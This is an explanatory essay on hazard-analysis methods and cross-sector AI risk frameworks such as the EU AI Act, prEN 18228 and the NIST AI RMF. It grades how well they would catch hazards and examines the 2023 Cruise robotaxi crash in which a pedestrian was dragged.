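# Generic and sector-specific hazard analysis for machine-learning systems in cars, medicine and rail

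## How hazard analysis works, and what counts as catching a hazard

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies how a product could hurt someone before it goes into use. Makers of cars, medical devices and railway signalling have done it for decades, under safety standards specific to each industry. All three industries now also use learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Newer frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), exist alongside the industry standards and cover managing the risks of artificial intelligence in any field. A hospital software firm and a robotaxi company that follow such a framework go through much the same steps.

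Some machine-learning systems have hurt people or come close to it. The records of those incidents can be used to judge whether an analyst following a cross-sector framework would have written down the hazard beforehand, and whether the industry's own standard would have worked better. This comparison requires a fixed vocabulary and a rule for what counts as finding a hazard.

### From hazard to harm

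The usual vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

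In a motorised garage door, the heavy moving door is the hazard, even when nobody is near it. A hazardous situation begins when a child runs under the door. The hazardous event is the door coming down on the child, and the harm is the child's broken collarbone. Guide 51 splits the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the injury. Safety devices can act on different parts of this probability. A light beam across the doorway that stops the motor when interrupted makes the event less likely, while a motor that reverses on contact limits the injury.

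Definitions of harm vary. Guide 51 includes damage to property and the environment. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely from within the US Defense Department, adds damage to society and to the mission. Below, harm means injury or other damage to people, and I note where a framework's definition is broader or narrower. Definitions of risk also vary. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, notes that ISO also has a general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A missed sales target is a risk in that sense, so a company could complete an honest and thorough risk assessment without considering whether anyone might get hurt.

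### Four ways of finding hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing the components of a product or the steps of a process, then asks how each could fail and traces the effects. For example, the door's spring could snap and let the door drop, or dirt could cover the lens of the light beam so that the motor gets no signal to stop. In an extended version, the analyst also scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, and ranks the results. Guidance on quality risk management from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, notes that the method relies on understanding the product and the process, so the analyst needs to know what the parts are and how such parts fail. FMEA can easily miss the hazard to someone who leans into the doorway above the light beam, because no part has failed.

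Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst writes the feared event at the top, "door closes on a person", and works down through its causes, joining them with AND and OR. Here the door must be closing AND the beam must miss the person AND the reversing motor must fail. If the beam misses once in 1,000 such closings and the reversal independently fails once in 1,000, the chance of both is one in a million. The arithmetic often goes wrong because the failures are not independent. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose maker expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, and the system for clearing smoke also failed because the battery malfunction had cut its power. Someone must think of the top event before a fault tree can be built, so the method is much better at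 explaining known hazards than at finding new ones.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each thing the system should do and applies a short list of guide words to it. The IET list includes none, too much, too little, too early, too late, opposite and other than. Applied to the garage door, "too early" gives a door that starts down while the car is still halfway in. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds up patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. They used a descendant of HAZOP with five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value), together with the fourth method below. Many of the hazards they found came from premature actions, bad timing and people misreading the state of the robot, and involved no broken component. The team needs a statement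 of what the system is for, because the guide words describe deviations from that purpose. Stefanakos and colleagues add that the results depend on the imagination of the analysts, and on the finished machine matching the design they analysed.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the system states that lead to them, then diagrams who or what gives commands to what, and which feedback comes back. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. The analyst then asks why a person or computer might do that. Whether a command is dangerous depends heavily on context. For example, telling a garage door to close is fine unless someone is underneath. For the same reason, Leveson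 and Thomas define hazard more narrowly than Guide 51 does. They would reject "heavy moving door" as a hazard, because the door is meant to move, but accept "door descends while a person is beneath it".

Their standard example of why this matters is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though every part worked as designed. Sensors on its legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software engineers had also set the landing program to start early, to even out the load on the processor. The program registered the false signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

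Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and more. Leveson developed STPA, and the evidence they cite is a set of workshop presentations, so this is best read as an advocate's claim. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) relays a more concrete result from a Google pilot study. Two engineers, working part-time over five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major service incidents. STPA requires the analyst to know at least roughly who controls what, and Leveson and Thomas concede that their diagrams do not usually capture purely physical relations such as proximity or the spread of fire. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) sensibly suggests using fault trees for systems that are mostly hardware and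 STPA where software and complex interactions dominate.

### What changes when the software is learned

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the light beam with a camera and a learned person-detector. The door gets safer in one respect, because the camera covers the whole doorway and the beam covered only a line. But nobody has written down what a person looks like. The training pictures serve as the specification instead, and they are incomplete. A HAZOP team can still ask what happens if the detector reports "nobody" when somebody is there, but it can no longer look up when that will happen in a requirements document.

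When the detector misses a child crouching in a padded coat, the camera and processor are working and the code is running as written. Car engineers call safety from this kind of hazard safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the problem "correct but inadequate function". The older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, but *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a component can rate as non-critical in the analysis of faults and still contribute to a hazard when nothing has failed. The Mars lander shows that conventional software can fail this way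 too, but learned detectors ordinarily do, because any such detector will be wrong some of the time.

How often the detector is wrong, and about whom, depends heavily on the data. If few of the training pictures show people sitting or lying down, the detector will probably be worse at finding them, and inspecting the code won't reveal this. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the car industry's guidance on learned components, shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and the tools. It also criticizes the guidance for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The analysis of what could hurt people therefore has to be done elsewhere.

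Behaviour also changes with the setting. A detector that performs well in a Spanish summer may do badly against low winter sun on snow, and an update can change its performance again. Kapusta and colleagues note that small changes to a neural network's input can produce chaotic changes in its output, and that testers cannot try every condition. The IET guide suggests adding prompts for learned components to the old guide words, including inaccurate prediction and distribution shift (a drift in conditions away from those in the training data). It also suggests including a data scientist in the analysis. Both suggestions are good, but the prompt "distribution shift" only directs a garage-door engineer to look for some change in conditions, and the engineer still needs to know that children chase balls under doors.

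### Cross-sector and sector standards

Facts of that kind have to come from people who know the product, and a standard is one place to record them. ISO/IEC Guide 51 distinguishes basic safety standards, which apply to a wide range of products, from group standards for families of products and product standards for a single type. IEC 61508 is the basic standard on functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control system working properly. Industries have their own counterparts, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and EN 50126 and EN 50129 for railways. Standards bodies are now adding cross-sector documents on learned systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report on methods and risk factors. A specification of the same name is meant to turn the report into requirements, and the part that gives examples of application was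 still a committee draft in April 2026.

The most important difference is who identifies the hazards. Under Guide 51, the committee drafting a standard can either assess the risks itself, for hazards it already knows, or leave the assessment to the manufacturer who uses the standard. The guide also advises drafters to consider adding an annex that lists hazards common to the product. A committee on garage doors can note that children play under them, but one writing for every AI system cannot list such specific hazards and has to offer a procedure for finding them instead.

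A cross-sector framework has the advantage of covering products that have no standards committee of their own, and it may also cover harms that an industry has never thought of as safety matters. A sector's list of hazards comes mostly from past accidents, so it will lack new kinds of hazard. Guide 51 warns that the absence of an accident history does not necessarily mean low risk. Some sector standards also lack a useful list, and Guide 51 cites ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, as an example of a standard whose users identify the hazards themselves. To find out what help a document gives, an analyst has to read its wording with a particular hazard in mind.

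### The coverage grades

In every case below, that wording gets one of four grades. The table shows the grades for one invented hazard, a garage door that closes on a crouching child because the detector missed the child.

| Grade | Meaning | Invented wording that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The hazard itself appears in the text | "The detector may miss people who crouch, sit or lie in the doorway." |
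| Prompted | A question in the text would lead a competent outsider to the hazard | "In what postures might people of different ages enter the path of the door?" |
| Contained | A category is wide enough to hold the hazard but gives no lead | "Identify foreseeable risks to health and safety." |
| Absent | Nothing in the text covers the hazard | A text that deals only with electrical faults in the motor |

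The competent outsider is an engineer who knows how to run a risk assessment but has never worked on garage doors and has not heard about the accident. Most disputes will be over whether to choose "prompted" or "contained", and the test is whether the wording narrows the search. "Consider the conditions of use" counts as "contained", because it would make the outsider think of rain, dust and darkness long before a crouching child. "Consider how children behave differently from adults" would bring the child to mind quickly, so it counts as "prompted".

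Whether an analysis counts as catching a hazard depends largely on how specifically the hazard is described. Almost any text about person-detectors mentions "person not detected", but none will mention a case as specific as a four-year-old in a grey coat at dusk. The useful level of detail is the one at which an engineer could act on the hazard. For the garage door that level is posture, because test pictures of crouching people would expose the weakness.

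A grade also doesn't measure whether anyone would act on the entry. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, ran an adapted STPA on an app that recommends hiking trails, using a language model for much of the listing. From 20 groups of stakeholders they got 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and they merged the hazards into 50. The model's analysis of the losses took a few minutes and cost under two dollars. One of the 50 hazards was recommending trails during hazardous conditions, so even an app that looks harmless could lead to a walker's death. Another was the lack of a central dashboard. Leveson and Thomas, who advise keeping to seven to ten system-level hazards, would presumably call that a cause at most. A very long list is more likely to include the right hazard, but people may be less likely to notice it.

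### Limits of the grades

Anyone who grades a text after an accident already knows what went wrong. Hong and colleagues argue that "unintended consequence" only means that nobody anticipated the problem, and that developers could have anticipated many such problems. That seems right, but knowing about the accident also makes a grader generous. After an accident involving a crouching child, a question about postures looks like an obvious pointer to crouching children. A better test would be to give the text to analysts who know nothing about the accident, as Leveson and Thomas report was done in some comparisons of STPA with older methods. The grades here are one reading of the published wording, without such a test, and "named" and "absent" are more reliable than the two grades in between.

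Using documented incidents as the cases also biases the results, because they include only hazards that were not prevented. If an engineer finds a hazard in a standard's annex and designs it out, there is no accident report to count. A tally of incidents will therefore understate what any standard achieves, and probably understates the older sector standards most.

The grades rest only on text that is free to read, which for a priced standard may be an abstract and a few sample pages. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the SOTIF standard and the same for its guidance on AI in road vehicles, while NIST's framework is free. A grade of "absent" is therefore less reliable for a priced standard than for a free one. Many of the sector standards are priced, so the grades will tend to understate what they cover.

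Finally, an accident is not evidence about a framework if the firm never used it. Kapusta and colleagues write that much of the literature on safety and risk management is "often ignored for AI systems", and Hong and colleagues say that developers of machine-learning products seldom look for hazards in advance. The grades measure whether an analyst who worked through the framework in good faith would have identified the hazard. If the analyst would have identified it and someone was hurt anyway, the failure lies with the firm that didn't use the framework, or with the manager who read the analysis and released the product.

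## The draft European AI risk management standard and other cross-sector frameworks

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of some regulated products, to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must then estimate and evaluate those risks, take measures against them, and revise the analysis as they learn from systems already in use.

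Most of this wording names a category of hazard without helping an analyst find specific hazards in it. A garage-door engineer who has never thought of crouching children won't think of them on reading "reasonably foreseeable". One paragraph of the article is more helpful because it requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. An engineer who has to think about children near a garage door will fairly soon picture one bending down for a ball. That paragraph therefore narrowly qualifies as "prompted" on the coverage scale.

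Article 9 also leaves a gap, because its identification step mentions only use in line with the intended purpose. Misuse first comes up when the provider estimates the risks, but the provider has to identify a risk before estimating it. A sensible provider will therefore look for risks from intended use and from misuse at the same time. The duty also extends only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

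The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law presumes a high-risk system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal. The wording of the risk management standard could therefore determine how thoroughly many providers look for hazards.

### The draft and its medical ancestor

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing that standard. In May 2026 their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, sent out a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), better known as prEN 18228. The free sample ends on page 13, partway through the definitions. Only the headings are public for the remaining definitions, the requirements (clauses 4 to 12) and the annexes. The full text is in the paid edition, which costs at least 173.40 euros from DIN, the German standards body.

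The draft's headings follow those of ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, almost one for one. Both documents start with management responsibilities, staff competence, a plan and a file, then go from intended use and foreseeable misuse through hazards, estimation and control to a final review and the collection of information after sale. The draft even takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971. The main European cross-sector text on AI risk is thus largely a generalized medical-device standard. Because ISO 14971 leaves its users to identify hazards, the procedure JTC 21 borrowed is good but lists few of them.

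The committee added a clause on testing, several pages on how a provider decides what risk is acceptable, and an annex on fundamental rights. The draft's contents list has no heading for benefit-risk analysis, the step in ISO 14971 in which a manufacturer weighs a remaining risk against the medical benefit. JTC 21 declined to write the standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

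One such difference is that the draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and excludes risks to organisations, such as missing a sales target. It counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft is therefore narrower than Guide 51 on property and the environment, but considerably wider on rights. For example, if a garage door's camera films the neighbours' children all day, the provider has a risk to manage under the draft that a committee of door engineers might never have considered.

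### The steps, applied to a garage door

Suppose a manufacturer applies the draft to the door with the learned person-detector. The analysis starts from the intended purpose, which the draft defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. If the brochure shows children playing in the driveway while the door closes by itself, the engineers have to analyse that use, whether or not they planned for it. This definition is useful because marketing departments often promise more than the engineers tested.

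The next item is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional or accidental and can result from human behaviour or from other systems. For example, teenagers may race a closing garage door, or a home assistant may shut every door in the house at ten o'clock. Under a note to the definition, foreseeable human behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users". In the ordinary sense, a user does not include a child under a garage door, a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi or a patient whose doctor consults a warning model. An engineer who reads the note literally could consider the owner, the tenant and the installer but miss the people who are merely nearby. The draft's definition of "user", which is in the paid part, may be wide enough to include them.

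The provider then identifies the characteristics of the system that affect risk. For medical devices, the ISO guide that accompanies ISO 14971 has a long list of questions for this step, such as whether the device touches the patient. JTC 21 is planning something similar for AI. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government portal on standards, lists a checklist for AI risk management among the committee's unfinished projects as of July 2026. For a learned detector, good questions would cover who appears in the training images and what happens after an update.

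The clause on identifying hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations takes up about two pages. Annex A adds five pages of examples. According to the contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), these include a table linking hazards to risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. ISO 14971 uses "foreseeable sequence of events" where the draft uses "risk scenario". In the garage door example, the risk scenario would be that the child crouches for a ball and the detector reports nobody, which links the powered door to the child beneath it.

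Judging by the headings, only Annex A appears to list hazards. The annex is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it, and its five pages have to cover everything from exam grading to surgical robots. Based on the free text, the draft provisionally gets "contained" for the garage door, but a single row in the annex about people whom a detector misses could raise that grade to "prompted".

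Missing a hazard early can make the later risk estimate far too low. If 100,000 doors each close 1,000 times a year, and a child is crouching underneath in one closing per million, there will be 100 such closings a year. If the detector misses one crouching child in 20, doors will come down towards five children a year. An engineer who never considered posture would use the miss rate for people in general, say one in 1,000, and would expect one such event every ten years. The arithmetic would be correct, but the estimate would be too low by a factor of 50.

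The draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, so two manufacturers could reach the same risk estimate, make opposite decisions and both conform. The only real constraint in the free text is that the provider must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft explains as current good practice rather than the latest research. For example, if nearly every door on the market reverses on contact, a manufacturer would struggle to defend one that doesn't, but someone has to know what other doors do to make that comparison.

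Article 9 sets an order of preference for controlling risks. The manufacturer should first remove or reduce the risk by design as far as technically feasible, then mitigate what remains, then inform and train the people who use the system. For example, it could retrain the detector on crouching people, then add a reversing edge, and only then consider a warning sticker. It then evaluates the risk left after these controls, called the residual risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Another heading covers the completeness of risk control. The equivalent step in ISO 14971 only checks that the manufacturer has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified, so it can't reveal one that was missed.

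Testing in real-world conditions could still expose the weakness if children happen to be around or the testers decide to crouch. The last clause covers collecting and reviewing information from before and after the product goes on the market. Information collected after sale could also reveal the weakness, but a child may already have been hurt by then.

### The enquiry and the current status

On 7 May 2026, the draft went out for public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. This step had been due on 12 February 2025, and publication is planned for 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue record, *AI Risk Management*. In Finland, the comment period closed on 9 July, according to the national standards body, SFS (2026). In Germany, the comment period for the bilingual edition ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI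 Risk Management* (2026).

The public records don't include the result of the enquiry. DIN's project page lists two drafts from 2026 and no final standard, so prEN 18228 is still a draft, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. In October 2026, European Parliament Research counted only one published harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management. The Commission originally wanted the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025.

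The delay has also changed the procedure. A standard can now go straight from a positive enquiry to publication without the usual formal vote, under a decision that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 takes that route, the first edition may well omit any hazard that a Finnish reviewer has reported missing from Annex A. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in this work, which seems overdue for texts that carry legal weight and that people must pay to read.

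### Procedures and lists in the other frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, 2023) is voluntary and defines harm broadly enough to include damage to organisations and ecosystems. It has four functions: GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. In MAP, a team works out what could go wrong, guided by 18 short statements of what it should have done by the end. Most of these are purely procedural. Under MAP 1.1, for instance, the team documents the intended purposes, the users and their expectations, and the "prospective settings in which the AI system will be deployed". For the settings, it could write just "residential driveways".

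Some of the statements narrow the search more. MAP 2.2 covers the system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its output, which should lead the door's engineers to ask what the detector was never trained to see. MAP 2.3 adds the "representativeness" of the data and "construct validation", which means checking that the quantity a system measures stands for the thing its developers care about. If the detector has learned to find movement rather than people, for example, it may miss a frightened child who freezes. These statements are good prompts for finding weaknesses in a model but less useful for finding who gets hurt, since comparing the training pictures with the people in the doorway only helps an engineer who knows how those people behave.

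MAP 5.1 comes closest to providing a way to find actual hazards. Under it, the team draws on "past uses of AI systems in similar contexts, public incident reports" and feedback from outsiders. An engineer who looked up garage-door accidents would learn about the danger to children within minutes. But the statement concerns the likelihood and magnitude of "each identified impact", so read strictly, it covers only using accident records to rate hazards the team has already found. A team might also search only for accidents with AI systems and miss decades of injuries from ordinary doors. Still, it is fairer to read MAP 5.1 as a way to find new hazards too, because few people who check a probability in accident reports will ignore an accident they hadn't thought of.

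An appendix to the framework also lists ways AI systems differ from ordinary software. For example, their training data may not represent the setting of use, and their datasets may be out of date. The list covers learned systems in general, not particular applications.

ISO and IEC's guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), has more lists and differs in defining risk in terms of objectives, an approach it takes from ISO 31000, the general standard for managing an organisation's risks. One annex lists 11 possible objectives, including safety, fairness, privacy, maintainability and AI expertise. An organisation that works through the list will at least come across safety, which it might not under ISO 31000 alone, but injury to people competes with ten other concerns for its attention.

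A second annex lists seven sources of risk: complexity of the environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning itself, hardware, the system's life cycle, and the readiness of the technology. "Level of automation" is probably the most useful, because it leads to questions about who is in charge at a given moment and whether a person can take over in time. Many of the older accident lists were weak on those questions. For the crouching child, the nearest entries are the environment and machine learning, which are broad enough to include the hazard but don't identify it. Only the headings of these entries are free to read, and the full text is paid.

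ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI, starts later in the process, after someone has identified a hazard and decided that a control system should reduce the risk. It covers three situations. A learned component may carry out the safety function itself, as the door's detector does. An ordinary safety function, such as the reversing edge, may protect people from equipment that a learned system controls. Engineers may also use AI to help develop a safety function.

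The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to it. In Class I the existing standards suffice. In Class II they don't, but engineers can find other methods that give the necessary assurance, and in Class III no such methods are known. This classification helps a manufacturer decide whether to rely on the detector or keep the reversing edge. The report covers the ways a learned component can make a safety function fail. Identifying who might be under the door is part of the earlier hazard analysis.

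In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed the report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as under development. Its planned examples of application may be the most useful part for finding hazards, since each example has to be about a particular machine.

### Where sector knowledge comes in

All these documents depend on someone who knows the sector, but they involve that person at different points. prEN 18228 has a clause on personnel competence and starts its analysis from the context of use. NIST's framework goes further. MAP 1.2 calls for "broad domain and user experience expertise" in the team that establishes the context, and the framework lists domain experts and affected communities among those who should take part. It also recommends that work on AI safety learn from transport and healthcare and align with existing sector standards. ISO/IEC 23894 relies on the consultation and context-setting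 steps of ISO 31000. TR 5469 depends on a hazard analysis under IEC 61508 or its sector counterparts.

A critic can fairly object that this is circular. Analysts most need a framework when nobody on the team knows the sector, but the framework's main advice then is to find someone who does. A start-up making its first garage door may believe that its staff are competent, because nothing in the text shows them what they don't know. They could complete every step and still miss the danger to children.

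Defenders can reply that the drafters meant these texts to be adapted to particular sectors, and the documents support this. prEN 18228 allows other standards or regulations to require specific methods for a particular system, so a car standard could demand a HARA, the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment, within the same overall process. NIST provides for profiles, which adapt its framework to a setting, and gives hiring and fair housing as examples. JTC 21 is preparing guidance on applying risk management to critical digital infrastructure. On this view, it is unreasonable to fault a cross-sector standard for not mentioning children under doors.

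The reply correctly describes what the drafters intended, but it works only where somebody has written the second document. One exists for cars and medical devices, but not for the hiking app from the previous section. NIST's best-known profile, published in 2024, lists 12 risks of generative AI, so it adapts the framework to a technology rather than to a sector.

A general text doesn't have to be vague. The HAZOP guide word "too early" applies to a chemical plant, a garage door and a breast X-ray robot, and it helps analysts find real hazards in all of them. Any of these frameworks could add the question "Who is near the system without using it, and how might they behave?", which would fit on one line and cover pedestrians, patients and children. Article 9's paragraph on people under 18 shows that legislators can write such a prompt. The cross-sector texts are therefore abstract partly by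 choice, and a later edition could fix some of this without listing specific products.

### Prompts for grading the cases

The table gives the wording that an analyst could have used in each case, or just the headings where the full text must be bought. A prompt about past incidents counts only if the relevant accidents were already on the public record. Several of these documents were published after the accidents, so some of the grades are hypothetical.

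| Text | Prompt | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | A category |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Adverse impact on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups | A lead to particular people |
| prEN 18228 | Intended purpose, including claims in sales material | A lead to uses the engineers did not plan |
| prEN 18228 | Misuse through foreseeable human behaviour or other systems | A lead to users' habits and connected machines |
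| prEN 18228 | Examples of hazards in Annex A | A list, in the priced text |
| NIST, MAP 1.1 | Purposes, users, expectations and settings | A category |
| NIST, MAP 2.2 | Knowledge limits, and human use and oversight of outputs | A lead to blind spots and to the overseer's task |
| NIST, MAP 2.3 | Representative data and construct validation | A lead to gaps in the data and poor stand-ins |
| NIST, MAP 4 | Risks from all components, including third-party software and data | A lead to suppliers |
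| NIST, MAP 5.1 | Past uses, public incident reports and outside feedback | A lead to earlier accidents |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Level of automation | A lead to handovers between people and machines |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The other six sources of risk | Categories |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment | A lead to missing or weak backups |

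## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

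Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission after redacting parts of Exponent's. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines and criticised the car's design in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

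### From the first impact to the final stop

Times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops, because oncoming traffic blocks her way | about 15 mph |
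| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
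| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins, because her body resists the car's motion | moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs | 0 |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first collision. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. But Exponent also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, and the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that. Koopman points out that the robotaxi accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path. Koopman's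 reading fits the figures better, though a human driver might well have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to react to a surprise at night.

Nobody defends the car's second movement, and Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, the software used tracking data from just before contact. By then the pedestrian was lying so low and so close that the car's body hid most of her from the laser sensors. They detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered an "outermost lane stop",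 in which the car moves to the edge of the road, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another further on. Exponent calls the misread impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite misreading the impact.

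The software had also lost track of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the second movement, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Its error was misjudging where she was. Her lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected but did not identify them. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and found it already pulling over.

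Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The accident therefore falls largely under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems, covering versions from the previous two years. It warned that the problem could recur after a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground". The remedy was a software update that would have kept the car still. On the official form, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise marked the cause of the defect as "not reported".

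### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Car engineers look for such hazards with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes three steps. The analyst lists ways in which the system could malfunction, then combines each malfunction with driving situations to find the events that could hurt someone. Each of these hazardous events then gets three ratings:

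- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, according to how often the driving situation arises.
- Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the engineering has to be. If none of the three is zero, the standard's lookup table reduces to a sum. The maximum, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, gives ASIL D. Each point less lowers the level by one, so 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A total of 6 or less gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough and no ASIL applies. These are the results for the most severe injuries, S3:

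| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

### Rating a person under the car

The hazardous event "vehicle moves with a person underneath" would naturally be rated S3 for severity, since a car that drags someone can easily kill them. Controllability depends on who can intervene, and *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that the rating covers the driver and anyone else at risk. A robotaxi has no driver, and a person trapped under it can do nothing, so the rating is C3. In an ordinary car, an attentive driver would notice the bump and keep the car stopped, which might justify C1. The method therefore accounts for the missing driver, and the same paper predicts that driverless cars will get high ASILs for this reason.

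In this case the exposure rating cancels most of that effect. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, explains that analysts can rate exposure by how long a situation lasts or how often it arises, and that frequency suits faults that matter only in particular situations, such as an airbag that fails in a crash. A person under the car is plainly such a situation, so frequency applies. According to Cruise's filing, its cars had driven just over five million miles by October 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), in which the US vehicle safety regulator closed its investigation, reports five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians. That is very roughly one collision per million miles. At that rate, a motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one every 80 years or so, and only some of those would leave a person under the car, so the exposure rating is E1 at most.

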